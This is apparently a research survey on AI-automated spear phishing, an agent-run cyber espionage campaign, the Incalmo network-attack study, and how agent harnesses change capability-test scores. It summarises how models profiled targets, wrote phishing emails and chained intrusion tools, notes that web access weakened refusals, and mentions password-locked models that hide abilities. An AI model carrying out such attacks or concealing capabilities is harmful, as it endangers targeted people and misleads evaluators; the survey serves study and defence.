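### The cost of each target

Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write an email by hand, based on four attempts. Checking and correcting the model's work instead took less than three minutes. The fully automated version cost about four cents per email.

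Their economic model shows why this could matter more than the click rate. Suppose an email gets a click with probability p, a click leads to a payment with probability q, and each payment is worth $136. The average revenue per email is then

136 × p × q.

With p = 0.54 and q = 0.0235, the expected revenue per email is about $1.73. Half an hour of an expert's time costs $2.74 per email even at $5.47 an hour, the lower of the two wages in the model, so the attacker loses money. In the model, an automated email takes one minute of human time and five cents in other costs, for a total of about 14 cents. Expert and automated emails have almost equal click rates, so nearly all of automation's advantage comes from the time saved.

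These figures support Hazell's argument but rest on weak data. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of q for crime, so they used a value from ordinary online marketing. They also left out the time an attacker needs to turn a click into money. Once they included the cost of developing the system, about $16,000, an attacker needed roughly 10,000 targets to break even at this value of q.

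### Better facts or better writing

An automated email may work because a tool found useful facts or because the model writes persuasively. Heiding and colleagues can't separate these two effects because every model-written email in their study used web research. Their system produced accurate and useful profiles for 88% of participants. For another 8% it identified the right person but found little, and for 4% it found the wrong person. The system did far better than METR's agent had a year earlier, but participants were easier to identify because they had given their university and field when they signed up. Of the people who explained their reaction to a model-written email, about 40% said the personal details had made them trust it more, compared with about 20% for the expert email.

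Kim and colleagues tested web search most directly, because the same 60 people assessed emails from the same models with and without it. Search doubled GPT-4o's click rate, from 6 people to 12. Claude's rose from 13 people to 16, which could easily be chance. Claude without search also did slightly better than GPT-4o with it, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the tool. The paper's abstract says that the agents "boosted" the click rate by 46.67%, but that figure is the highest rate for any of the seven kinds of email, not an increase due to search, and it comes from a version that also changed the sender.

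Search helped less when there was little information to find about the target. Among participants outside universities, up to 40.7% said that none of the information in a search-based email matched them, and search did not change the share who said they would click on Claude's emails. Researchers often have public pages listing their projects and publications, and search raised the share of them who said they would click on either model's emails.

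The benefit of web tools was much clearer when the task was only to find information. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the names of students who worked with 50 computer science professors. The model alone mostly invented names. An agent that could open web pages and follow links found 99% of the students, and 99% of the names it gave were correct. Such names are rarely in a model's training data, so web tools gave the agent information that the model lacked, whereas the gain in clicks on emails was modest. Web access also made some models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so part of a tool's effect can come from weakening a safeguard rather than from providing new information.

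Czybik and colleagues report that tailoring "almost triples" the click rate. Their main comparison is uneven, however, because everyone who received a tailored email had information about them online, while most people who received a generic one did not. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, and these people clicked more often than the rest:

| Public information about the recipient | Tailored by a model | Generic, written by a model | Generic, written by a person |
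|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Across the first three rows, tailored emails got on average about 1.5 times as many clicks as the model's generic email and about twice as many as the human-written one. These ratios are rough, because each generic figure in those rows comes from about 100 people. Tailoring still seems to help, but less than the headline suggests.

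The study's best evidence about how well the models wrote comes from its human-tailored emails. A senior researcher with experience in phishing wrote to 100 randomly chosen people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The researcher had the same information as the models and used the same sender identities, yet 24.2% of recipients clicked, more than twice the models' rate. The models therefore had enough information to write much more convincing emails but used it poorly. A stronger model might close much of this gap without any new tools.

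More information about a person didn't make the models' emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as everyone else. Czybik and colleagues found that emails based on long profiles kept slightly fewer details and strayed further from the person's interests, which they suggest made the emails less convincing. But the differences in wording were small, and people with a large public presence may simply be more careful with unexpected email.

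### What nobody tested

None of these studies tested a sustained campaign. Heiding and colleagues and Czybik and colleagues sent one email to each person and counted clicks. Kim and colleagues sent no emails. METR's task allowed for replies, but its longest run never reached that stage.

A campaign of single emails requires little memory, as the largest study shows. The middle third of Czybik and colleagues' profiles were 477 to 656 tokens long, so the profiles of all 3,310 recipients probably totaled nearly two million tokens. No model had to process them together, because the harness ran the same short sequence for each person, at about three cents per email. A mistake about one recipient had no effect on the next.

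A campaign in which targets reply would be harder in ways these experiments can't measure. The agent would have to recognise who was writing, recall what it had already claimed and notice when a person had become suspicious. Errors would accumulate over a long exchange, and a false fact in a saved profile could spoil every later message to that person. But agents have become much better at other kinds of long tasks since 2024, so the failures of 2023 may no longer apply. A click is also only the start of an attack, and Heiding and colleagues left the later stages for future work.

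### Attacks on networks

Attackers have already used agents in other long operations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company says it stopped after detecting the first signs in mid-September 2025. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, and that Anthropic attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers breached only a small number of their targets.

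The most widely repeated claim about the operation is that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, treat this as a turning point, because people had directed much more of an earlier extortion campaign against 17 organisations. Outside security researchers questioned how autonomous the operation had been and complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check.

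The percentage is also hard to interpret. If an agent performs 900 routine checks and a person makes 100 decisions, the agent has done 90% of the work by count, even if the person chose every target and approved every important step. The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source security tools, so the case is better evidence that a model can coordinate existing tools over a long operation than that it can invent new kinds of attack.

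*Incalmo* (2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, tested language models with and without a library of high-level actions for attacking simulated computer networks. The model chooses each action, and specialised software works out the details. Anthropic reported early results in June 2025. Models with the library fully compromised 5 of 10 networks, each with 25 to 50 computers, and partly compromised 4 others. Without the library, they failed almost completely.

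The current version of the study covers 40 networks, and the system reached the critical data in 37 of them. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use. Smaller models also succeeded in most of the networks, and the researchers conclude that the library mattered more than model size. But the attacks used only known weaknesses, and the builders had designed some of the tools with these test networks in mind. Anthropic noted that attacking real networks would require new tools.

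Later models relied less on the library, as they did on parts of Anthropic's harnesses for long builds. In a January 2026 post quoted by RedGem, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the test networks using only standard open-source tools. A safety test based on earlier models' failures without the library would have been out of date within months.

### What defenders gain

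Defenders can use the same tools, with the advantage that they can test their own systems openly and fix what they find. The researchers built Incalmo for "red teaming", in which testers attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. If a test costs $15 and takes less than an hour, an organisation can repeat it after every major change.

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4, in a harness built for the task, to reconstruct a cyberattack. According to Anthropic, the laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. That estimate comes from the people who ran the project, so it is weaker evidence than a timed comparison. When one of the harness's tools failed, the model found another known method that worked. Anthropic argues that defenders should adopt such systems quickly so that attackers don't get the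 main benefit.

Models can also detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet assess 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), presents this result as prominently as the attacks.

The test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of all legitimate email would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 18, and a filter with that error rate would be useless in an office. The phishing emails were also an unusual mix, since 301 of the 363 came from the researchers' own system. The model caught all 301 but missed about ten of the 53 ordinary scams.

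Czybik and colleagues tested a commercial filter that their partner university already used, and it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. They didn't test a language model as a detector, so the two studies don't show whether one would have caught the rest. They noted that defenders can block a campaign once they recognise a feature its messages share, such as sender names.

Because some people will always click, Czybik and colleagues put the most emphasis on limiting the damage a click can do. Requiring a second form of identification makes a stolen password less useful, and restricting each account to the systems its owner needs limits how far an intruder can get. These measures work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email. The researchers also recommend training people to expect tailored messages and removing unnecessary personal details from public pages, though a university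 can't hide the names and roles of its staff. Heiding and colleagues suggest showing people the profile an automated search produces about them, so they can see what an attacker would find and remove details that don't need to be public.

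## How much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the harness

Results like those of the network-attack tests could show how much a good harness helps or how quickly better models stop needing it. Researchers disagree about which reading is right, and each side can cite experiments since late 2025.

### Two positions

One position holds that the harness is a large and lasting source of capability. Some researchers call a version of this the "binding-constraint thesis", a name that *Mingbird* (2026), a study of small models on ordinary computers, credits to Zhang and colleagues. A model can act only through its harness, and training can't give it today's prices or the output of a program that nobody has run yet. Better models still need good harnesses because people give them harder work, and Anthropic's separate evaluator still caught faults on such work. Harnesses also seem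 to have room for improvement. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), language models rewrote agents' harnesses, and the scores of both models tested kept rising as the time allowed for rewriting grew from 24 to 48 hours.

The opposing view is that a simple loop with a few good tools is enough, because elaborate harnesses mostly make up for failures that training gradually removes, such as forgetting the plan, skipping checks or stopping early. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repair tasks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% across three harnesses, including 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, which provides little more than a command line. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in a single harness made a much larger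 difference, raising the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. These figures come from separate reports rather than one controlled test. The lowest Opus score also belongs to the older Opus 4, so the harnesses may differ even less than the Opus range suggests.

Both sides accept that a model needs some harness. They disagree about how much a better harness adds once the model has basic tools, and whether that gain shrinks as models improve.

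### Time horizons in different harnesses

METR's main measure of an agent is its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

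p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 120 minutes and β is 1, the agent succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 30-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, not that the agent works for two hours. That rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR warns that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

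METR mostly uses two harnesses of its own, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Readers had asked whether these harnesses held models back compared with Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. In February 2026, METR published a test that measured Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex.

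METR used the bootstrap to check whether a difference could be due to chance. This method redraws the results at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the comparison each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these resamples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was usually ahead, but not often enough to rule out chance.

These percentages describe how often one harness did better, not by how much. Two equally good harnesses would produce a figure near 50%, but so could two somewhat different ones in a noisy test. METR checked whether Claude Code needed more tokens, one obvious explanation for the tie, but raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its horizon. METR also thinks that small changes to its versions of the two products might help moderately, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better,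 though probably not by more than a factor of two, which would still be a substantial gain in horizon.

The products may also be poorly suited to METR's tests, because their makers expect a person to be present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

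Only the Opus 4.5 result is evidence for a simple loop. Codex is also a simple loop, with longer instructions, and with GPT-5 it did no better than the more elaborate Triframe, and perhaps worse. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness for each model, so its test shows that developers' products do little better than a harness that already suits the model, but the simplest harness may not suit every model.

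### From 42% to 78% on CORE-Bench

The most striking evidence that the harness matters comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper. At the hardest level, the agent is given the paper's code and data and must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The benchmark's researchers had built one harness, CORE-Agent, to compare all models on equal terms. Nicholas Carlini then sent them results from another harness, Claude Code. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reported that Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% with Claude Code.

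Other Claude models gained less, and one did worse. The table uses each model's best score with CORE-Agent, from the project's pages on *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code*:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference, in tasks out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2%, at $169 | 77.8%, at $87 | 16 more |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4%, at $92 | 62.2%, at $68 | 8 more |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3%, at $100 | 46.7%, at $66 | 6 more |
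| Opus 4.1 | 51.1%, at $412 | 42.2%, at $332 | 4 fewer |

According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, each of these scores comes from a single run, and the costs ignore the discount for reusing stored prompts. A difference of four tasks out of 45 could easily be luck, so Opus 4.1 may not do better with CORE-Agent, but a difference of 16 tasks is unlikely to be luck.

Taken at face value, the scores for the two Opus models show why a gain can't always be divided between the model and the harness. Moving from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code raises the score by 27 points. But changing only the model or only the harness lowers it by 9 points, so whichever change is made second appears to add 36 points. A compute-equivalent gain has the same problem, because it describes what a technique adds to one particular model.

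Kapoor's team also found that the benchmark's automatic grading had marked some correct answers wrong because of tiny rounding differences or reasonable readings of unclear questions. After the team regraded eight tasks and removed one that had become impossible, Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%. The 42% with CORE-Agent comes from the old grading, so comparing it with 95% would count the corrections to the test as gains from the harness.

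Kapoor suggested two explanations for the original gap. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. The team's later results fit neither explanation well. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected the benchmark further, closed off shortcuts, added ten tasks and tested newer models on the resulting set of 39:

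| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode, an open-source harness | The developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

For Opus 4.5, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code was now three tasks. Part of the original 36-point gap may therefore have come from the old tasks and grading, although the reasoning settings also changed and the harness may have changed too. Opus 4.6 did best of all in CORE-Agent, the harness thought to have become unsuitable for strong Claude models. But GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower in CORE-Agent than in Codex at the same reasoning setting, a difference of 17 tasks.

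Differences in the agents' logs may help explain why. GPT-5.4 almost never answered by looking at a picture of a chart in Codex, but it did so in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent. Reading a chart worked well after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code and was looking for another way to answer. Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to rewrite a paper's code from scratch than to fix the specific fault. Across all harnesses, rewrites succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 95% for direct fixes. Agents may rewrite code more often on harder tasks, but the difference in success was just as large on tasks where agents had tried both.

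Nadgir and colleagues also infer that harnesses change which tasks a model can solve. Opus 4.5 got the same score in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, and it solved every task in at least one of three harnesses. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two agents that each fail 18% of tasks at random would get different results on about 11 or 12, and three attempts at a task in a single harness would usually include a success. Running each harness several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

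### Three harnesses and five models on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, set out to measure the effect of the harness directly and published the plan and predictions in advance. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question.

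The first harness was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, one copy of the model planned, another acted and a third judged whether the answer was finished. In the third harness, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The largest difference between harnesses was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but among the Claude models this was true only on the easier questions.

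The harnesses did not have the same tools, however. The ReAct loop had a web browser that it operated page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. (All three could run commands and Python.) Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Only the two planning harnesses had equal tools, and comparing those two gives a different picture:

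| Model, harder questions | ReAct | Plan, act and judge | Plan, then act | Largest gap | Gap with equal tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points | 1 point |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points | 3 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 11 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 4 points |

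For Opus and Sonnet, almost the whole gap disappears. The search tool may explain most of the gap, but both planning harnesses also had a planning step that ReAct lacked, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. Starace also switched off the models' private reasoning to save money. A model that can't reason before acting probably gains more from a harness that makes it write a plan, so the gaps might be smaller in ordinary use.

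Missing runs add to the uncertainty. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and all the missing ones were for Claude models. Most failed because Anthropic's web tool returned an error code that other software couldn't process. The table leaves out the runs with this fault. Counting them as wrong answers cuts the 28-point gap for Opus to 14 points. Leaving them out may inflate the planning harnesses' scores, because the fault tended to occur after the software had removed earlier web pages from a long history, and long histories probably go with hard questions.

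With the same tools, Haiku did about twice as well when a third copy of the model checked the answer as when it only followed a plan. Gemini did better without the checker. The harness can also change which model looks best, since Opus beats GPT-5.5 in one column of the table and loses to it by 20 points in another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports such reversals within other benchmarks, although an earlier study of 33 harnesses that Starace cites found the order of the models fairly stable.

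### Small differences on 642 software tasks

A larger experiment found much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks. One harness, Mini-SWE-agent, provides only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and don't have that time limit.

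| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Dan and colleagues then divided the variation in success and failure by source. The task accounted for 31.7% of it, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and particular pairings of model and harness for 0.36%. The remaining 65% was unexplained variation between runs. The model therefore accounted for about nine times as much of the variation as the harness.

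That ratio applies only to this set of models and harnesses. Adding a much weaker model would have increased the model's share, and adding a harness that couldn't run code would have increased the harness's share. The scores are also close to 100%, which leaves little room for either to make a difference. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, varied most between harnesses. Its scores with Pi and OpenCode differed by 7.5 points, even though the two harnesses offer similar tools.

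The harness had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. *BankerToolBench* (2026) similarly found that the choice among three harnesses had a modest effect on quality and a substantial effect on running time for investment-banking work with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

Whether stronger models rely less on the harness may depend on how a test defines success. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. On one measure, stronger models' scores varied less from harness to harness, with a correlation of −0.73 between strength and variation. On another, which appears to require a perfect score, the correlation was +0.16, which is practically none for ten models. Strong models may be able to pass a lenient test in any reasonable harness but still need a good one to get the last few details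 of a task right.

### Successes that did not need the tool

All these experiments compare overall scores, but an agent can call a tool and get the right answer when it could have answered without the tool. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that was asked what a glove in a photograph was made of. It wrote a program that loaded the photograph and displayed it unchanged, then answered correctly. A model without tools also got the answer right.

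Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this question by question in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*. They studied two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to crop images or calculate while they reason. For every question an agent answered correctly with tools, they also checked the same agent when told not to write code, and a text-only model. They had trained the text-only model on questions from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, after rewriting the worked examples to remove the tool calls.

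Of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one alternative. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the tool version corrected an error made by the no-tool version in 9.3% of cases and introduced a new error in 9.4%. For Thyme, these figures were 4.5% and 4.0%.

The text-only model matters because training can pass for a tool effect. A developer typically takes an existing model, trains it on thousands of examples that use tools, and compares the finished agent with the original model. The agent has tools, but it has also had more practice at the questions. A few of the results for DeepEyesV2 show the difference this makes:

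| Test | Original model | Agent with tools | Same agent, tools off | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small details in photographs (V* Bench) | 78.5 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 83.2 |
| Mathematics with diagrams (MathVerse) | 45.6 | 52.2 | 48.6 | 51.6 |
| Mathematics with diagrams (WeMath) | 34.6 | 37.8 | 43.1 | 46.3 |
| Questions about charts (ChartQA) | 86.2 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 83.4 |

On MathVerse, the text-only model beats the original by 6.0 points from training alone, and the agent with tools beats it by 6.6, so tools appear to add little. On WeMath, the original and text-only models both beat the agent. ChartQA is an exception, since only the agent improved on the original.

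In another test, Guo and colleagues deleted either the code that DeepEyesV2 had written or the result of running it before the agent answered. The agent's pattern of right and wrong answers stayed closer to normal when they kept the code and deleted the result. For this agent, writing a tool call seems to affect the answer even when the agent can't see the result. Thyme's answers stayed closer to normal when they kept the result and deleted the code.

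The 93.2% and 96.0% figures probably overstate how often the tools were unnecessary, because only one of the two alternatives had to solve each question. If each had a 70% chance of solving a question, independently of the other, at least one would succeed 91% of the time. Rerunning the agent with tools would have shown how many of its own successes it could repeat. The models were also small, came from one family, and answered questions about images they could already see. The result doesn't apply to tasks where the tool supplies something the model can't have, such as the names of a professor's current students.

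### A possible reconciliation

The two positions may both be right about different changes. Removing a tool or memory that the task requires should lower the score a lot, while replacing one adequate harness with another should change it little. Testing this requires a definition of "adequate" that doesn't depend on the score. Otherwise, any harness that does badly could be called inadequate afterwards. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness by what it shows the model, how it carries out the model's actions and when it ends the run. A harness can then count as adequate for a task if it lets the agent get all the information it needs, keep what later steps depend on, take every necessary action and continue until the work is done.

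| Comparison | Was something necessary missing? | Difference | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, self-chosen notes or retained reasoning | Yes, earlier reasoning | 62.7% against 99.9% | Yes |
| Ten models, with or without added notes | No, the history was still in the window | No model better | Partly, since several did worse |
| METR, Opus 4.5 in two harnesses | No | None detected | Yes |
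| SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 | No | At most 1.7 points | Yes |
| GAIA, Opus 4.7 with equal tools | No | 1 point | Yes |
| GAIA, Haiku 4.5 with equal tools | No | 26 points | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, Inkling | No | 7.5 points | No |
| Corrected CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent or Codex | Apparently not, since Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent | 44 points | No |

*AutoLab* (2026) tests agents on tasks that ask them to keep making a program faster. Models running in the mini-SWE-agent harness tended to submit their work too soon. That harness is adequate for fixing a bug, which has a clear end, but not for open-ended improvement, so the researchers added instructions to keep going.

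The reconciliation works well for strong models in harnesses that suit them. The cases that don't fit it all involve a harness that worked for one model but failed for another with the same tools. Adding that a harness must suit the model would explain these cases only if someone could predict which pairs will work. The evidence is mixed for the obvious prediction, that a model does best in the harness its developer trained it to use. GPT-5.4's results on CORE-Bench support it, but METR's results for Opus 4.5 don't, and Opus 4.6 scored three tasks higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code.

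If training is the cause, the idea that better models take over the harness's work needs qualifying, because a model that has learned to work in one harness may need less help there and still do badly in others. NVIDIA's experiment is consistent with this, since most of a large gain from training seemed to be skill with one harness.

### Adding one component at a time

*MedicalHarness* comes closest to the experiment that could settle the dispute. It changes the harness while keeping the model, tasks, context window, time limit and software for running the model the same, and it separates the effects of the model, the harness, the pairing of the two and variation between repeated runs. But each harness runs as its makers released it, with its own prompts, tool formats and stopping rules, so the overall comparison can't show which of these makes one harness do better than another.

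A decisive test could start with a loop that runs commands and add every combination of web search, a saved log, a planner and a separate checker, which gives 2⁴ = 16 harnesses. Every harness would get the same tasks and the same total budget of tokens, including those used by the planner and checker. Otherwise a checker might help only because it allows more attempts. With three runs of each of 100 tasks, one model would need 16 × 100 × 3 = 4,800 runs, somewhat fewer than Starace planned for five models. Each component is in half of the harnesses, so every run helps measure the effects of all four, along with any effects that appear only in combination.

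The test would need at least an older and a newer model from each of two developers. Some tasks should require current information and others should overflow the context window, since otherwise the test couldn't measure the value of search and the log. Also giving the newer models harder tasks would test whether they no longer benefit from a planner or checker, or still benefit when the work is more difficult.

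If a simple loop is enough, the planner and checker should help less with each new model, even on the harder tasks. If the harness is a lasting source of capability, they should help again as the tasks get harder. If the reconciliation is right, removing search or the log should greatly lower every model's score on tasks that require them, while removing the planner or checker should have little effect. The reconciliation would be wrong if the planner and checker changed scores by 20 points or more for some models and not at all for others, as the GAIA results for Haiku suggest they might.

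## What a capability test shows when tools can be added later

GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Cases like this support a common argument about capability tests:

1. A test measures a model in one harness, with one budget.
2. After release, people can give the model other tools, more memory or a larger budget.
3. Some of these additions improve its performance.
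4. The test result is therefore a lower bound on what people can get the model to do.

According to Starace, METR's paper on its time-horizon method treats the figures as reasonable lower bounds. METR had spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two of the models, and less on the others.

### The argument, premise by premise

In the notation used earlier, a test reports one value of E(M, T, R, B), the score of model M with tools T, saved memory R and budget B. What people can get the model to do is the highest value they can reach with any tools, memory and budget available to them. Call this E*(M). If the test conditions T₀, R₀ and B₀ are among those available, then

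E(M, T₀, R₀, B₀) ≤ E*(M),

because the highest value in a set can't be lower than any other value in it. Harmful additions don't weaken this argument, since users can leave them out. The inequality would hold even if no addition helped, but the two sides would then be equal.

The third premise therefore affects only the size of the difference, and there is plenty of evidence that the difference can be large. Starace cites a forecasting study that lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified as 33% with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot.

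The second premise depends on what access people have to the model. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can retrain the model and put it in any harness. Lifland and colleagues argue that risk assessments of open, stolen or leaked models should allow for such enhancements. A company that hosts its model can refuse requests or withdraw the model, but users often run their own harnesses and can change them without asking the company. Thousands of developers may also work with a model for years after its release, whereas a few people may have tested it for several weeks beforehand.

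Developers sometimes give testers a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, or let them retrain it. Ordinary users can't recreate these conditions, so the inequality may not hold for them, though it still holds for someone who has the model's weights.

Even where the conclusion holds, it is about the best use anyone can make of a model. A safety assessment should measure this, because one skilled attacker may be enough to cause harm. But a hospital choosing software needs to know what its own staff will achieve with it, which may be well below the test score.

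### Scores that are too high

A measured score can exceed the true value of E by luck, and choosing the highest-scoring of several harnesses makes this more likely. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks in any of ten harnesses. Each score will typically vary by about five points from run to run, and the highest of the ten scores will average about 58%, eight points above the true rate. To avoid this bias, a tester can choose the harness using one set of tasks and report its score on another.

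A harness can also raise a model's score by supplying part of the solution, as when its builders write the structure of the benchmark into the prompt. The model may also have memorised solutions during training. In either case, the score is still correct for those tasks, but it isn't a lower bound for new ones. Opus 4.6, for example, failed on an unfamiliar game in a harness that had worked well on a familiar one.

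Gains on a benchmark may also fail to carry over because real work is less tidy. An agent that checks every step may do well when a script grades the result and the token limit is generous, but exceed its budget in an office. A score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do only for tasks like those in the test, and only if chance and hints haven't inflated it and users can recreate the conditions.

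### METR's treatment of failed runs

In guidelines from March 2024, METR (2024) set out a way to estimate what a model could do with moderate further effort, without making all of that effort first. Evaluators train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best harness available. At a minimum, the model needs to be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks that outgrow its context window. Evaluators then improve the agent on a set of practice tasks and sort its failures into three kinds before the final test:

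| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then accept any failures that remain |
| Trade-off | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks and accept what remains |

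Evaluators can reasonably count a run that failed because of a formatting bug as a success, since a user could fix the bug in an afternoon. However, METR acknowledges that this method will underestimate a model if evaluators overlook an easy fix, and overestimate it if they mistake a real limitation for a spurious failure.

The guidelines' checks include having a third party read the transcripts of failed runs and comparing scores on the practice tasks with scores on the final test. A much higher practice score suggests that the harness fits the practice tasks too closely. Evaluators can also practise on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If they can't recover an ability they know is there, they have reason to doubt their results on other models.

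METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet done a full evaluation this way. Later results show that it is hard to sort real failures from ones that can be fixed. METR's examples of real failures included trouble using information from earlier in the context and fitting the state of a long task into the window. Better harnesses have since reduced both problems for some models, as Astra's results show. An evaluator who followed the guidelines in 2024 could have correctly reported that such failures had no obvious fix, and a developer could still have fixed them two years later.

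### How large a margin to add

The hardest objection to answer about the lower-bound argument is that nobody can measure an improvement that doesn't exist yet. Without an estimate of the improvement's size, the argument applies equally to every model, so it gives no reason to worry about one more than another.

The effects of better testing are hard to add up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and works down to 9.9% through nine changes, such as removing tools or using a simpler harness. Only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also changes the model. The rest are estimates from other comparisons. The paper presents the total as an illustration, and the total shouldn't be used to measure what tools add.

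METR suggested a safety margin to allow for tools added later. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches eight hours, and a model's horizon is measured at two hours. With a threefold margin, the developer treats the horizon as six hours and can release the model without those safeguards. If a later harness lengthens the horizon fivefold, to ten hours, the margin was too small.

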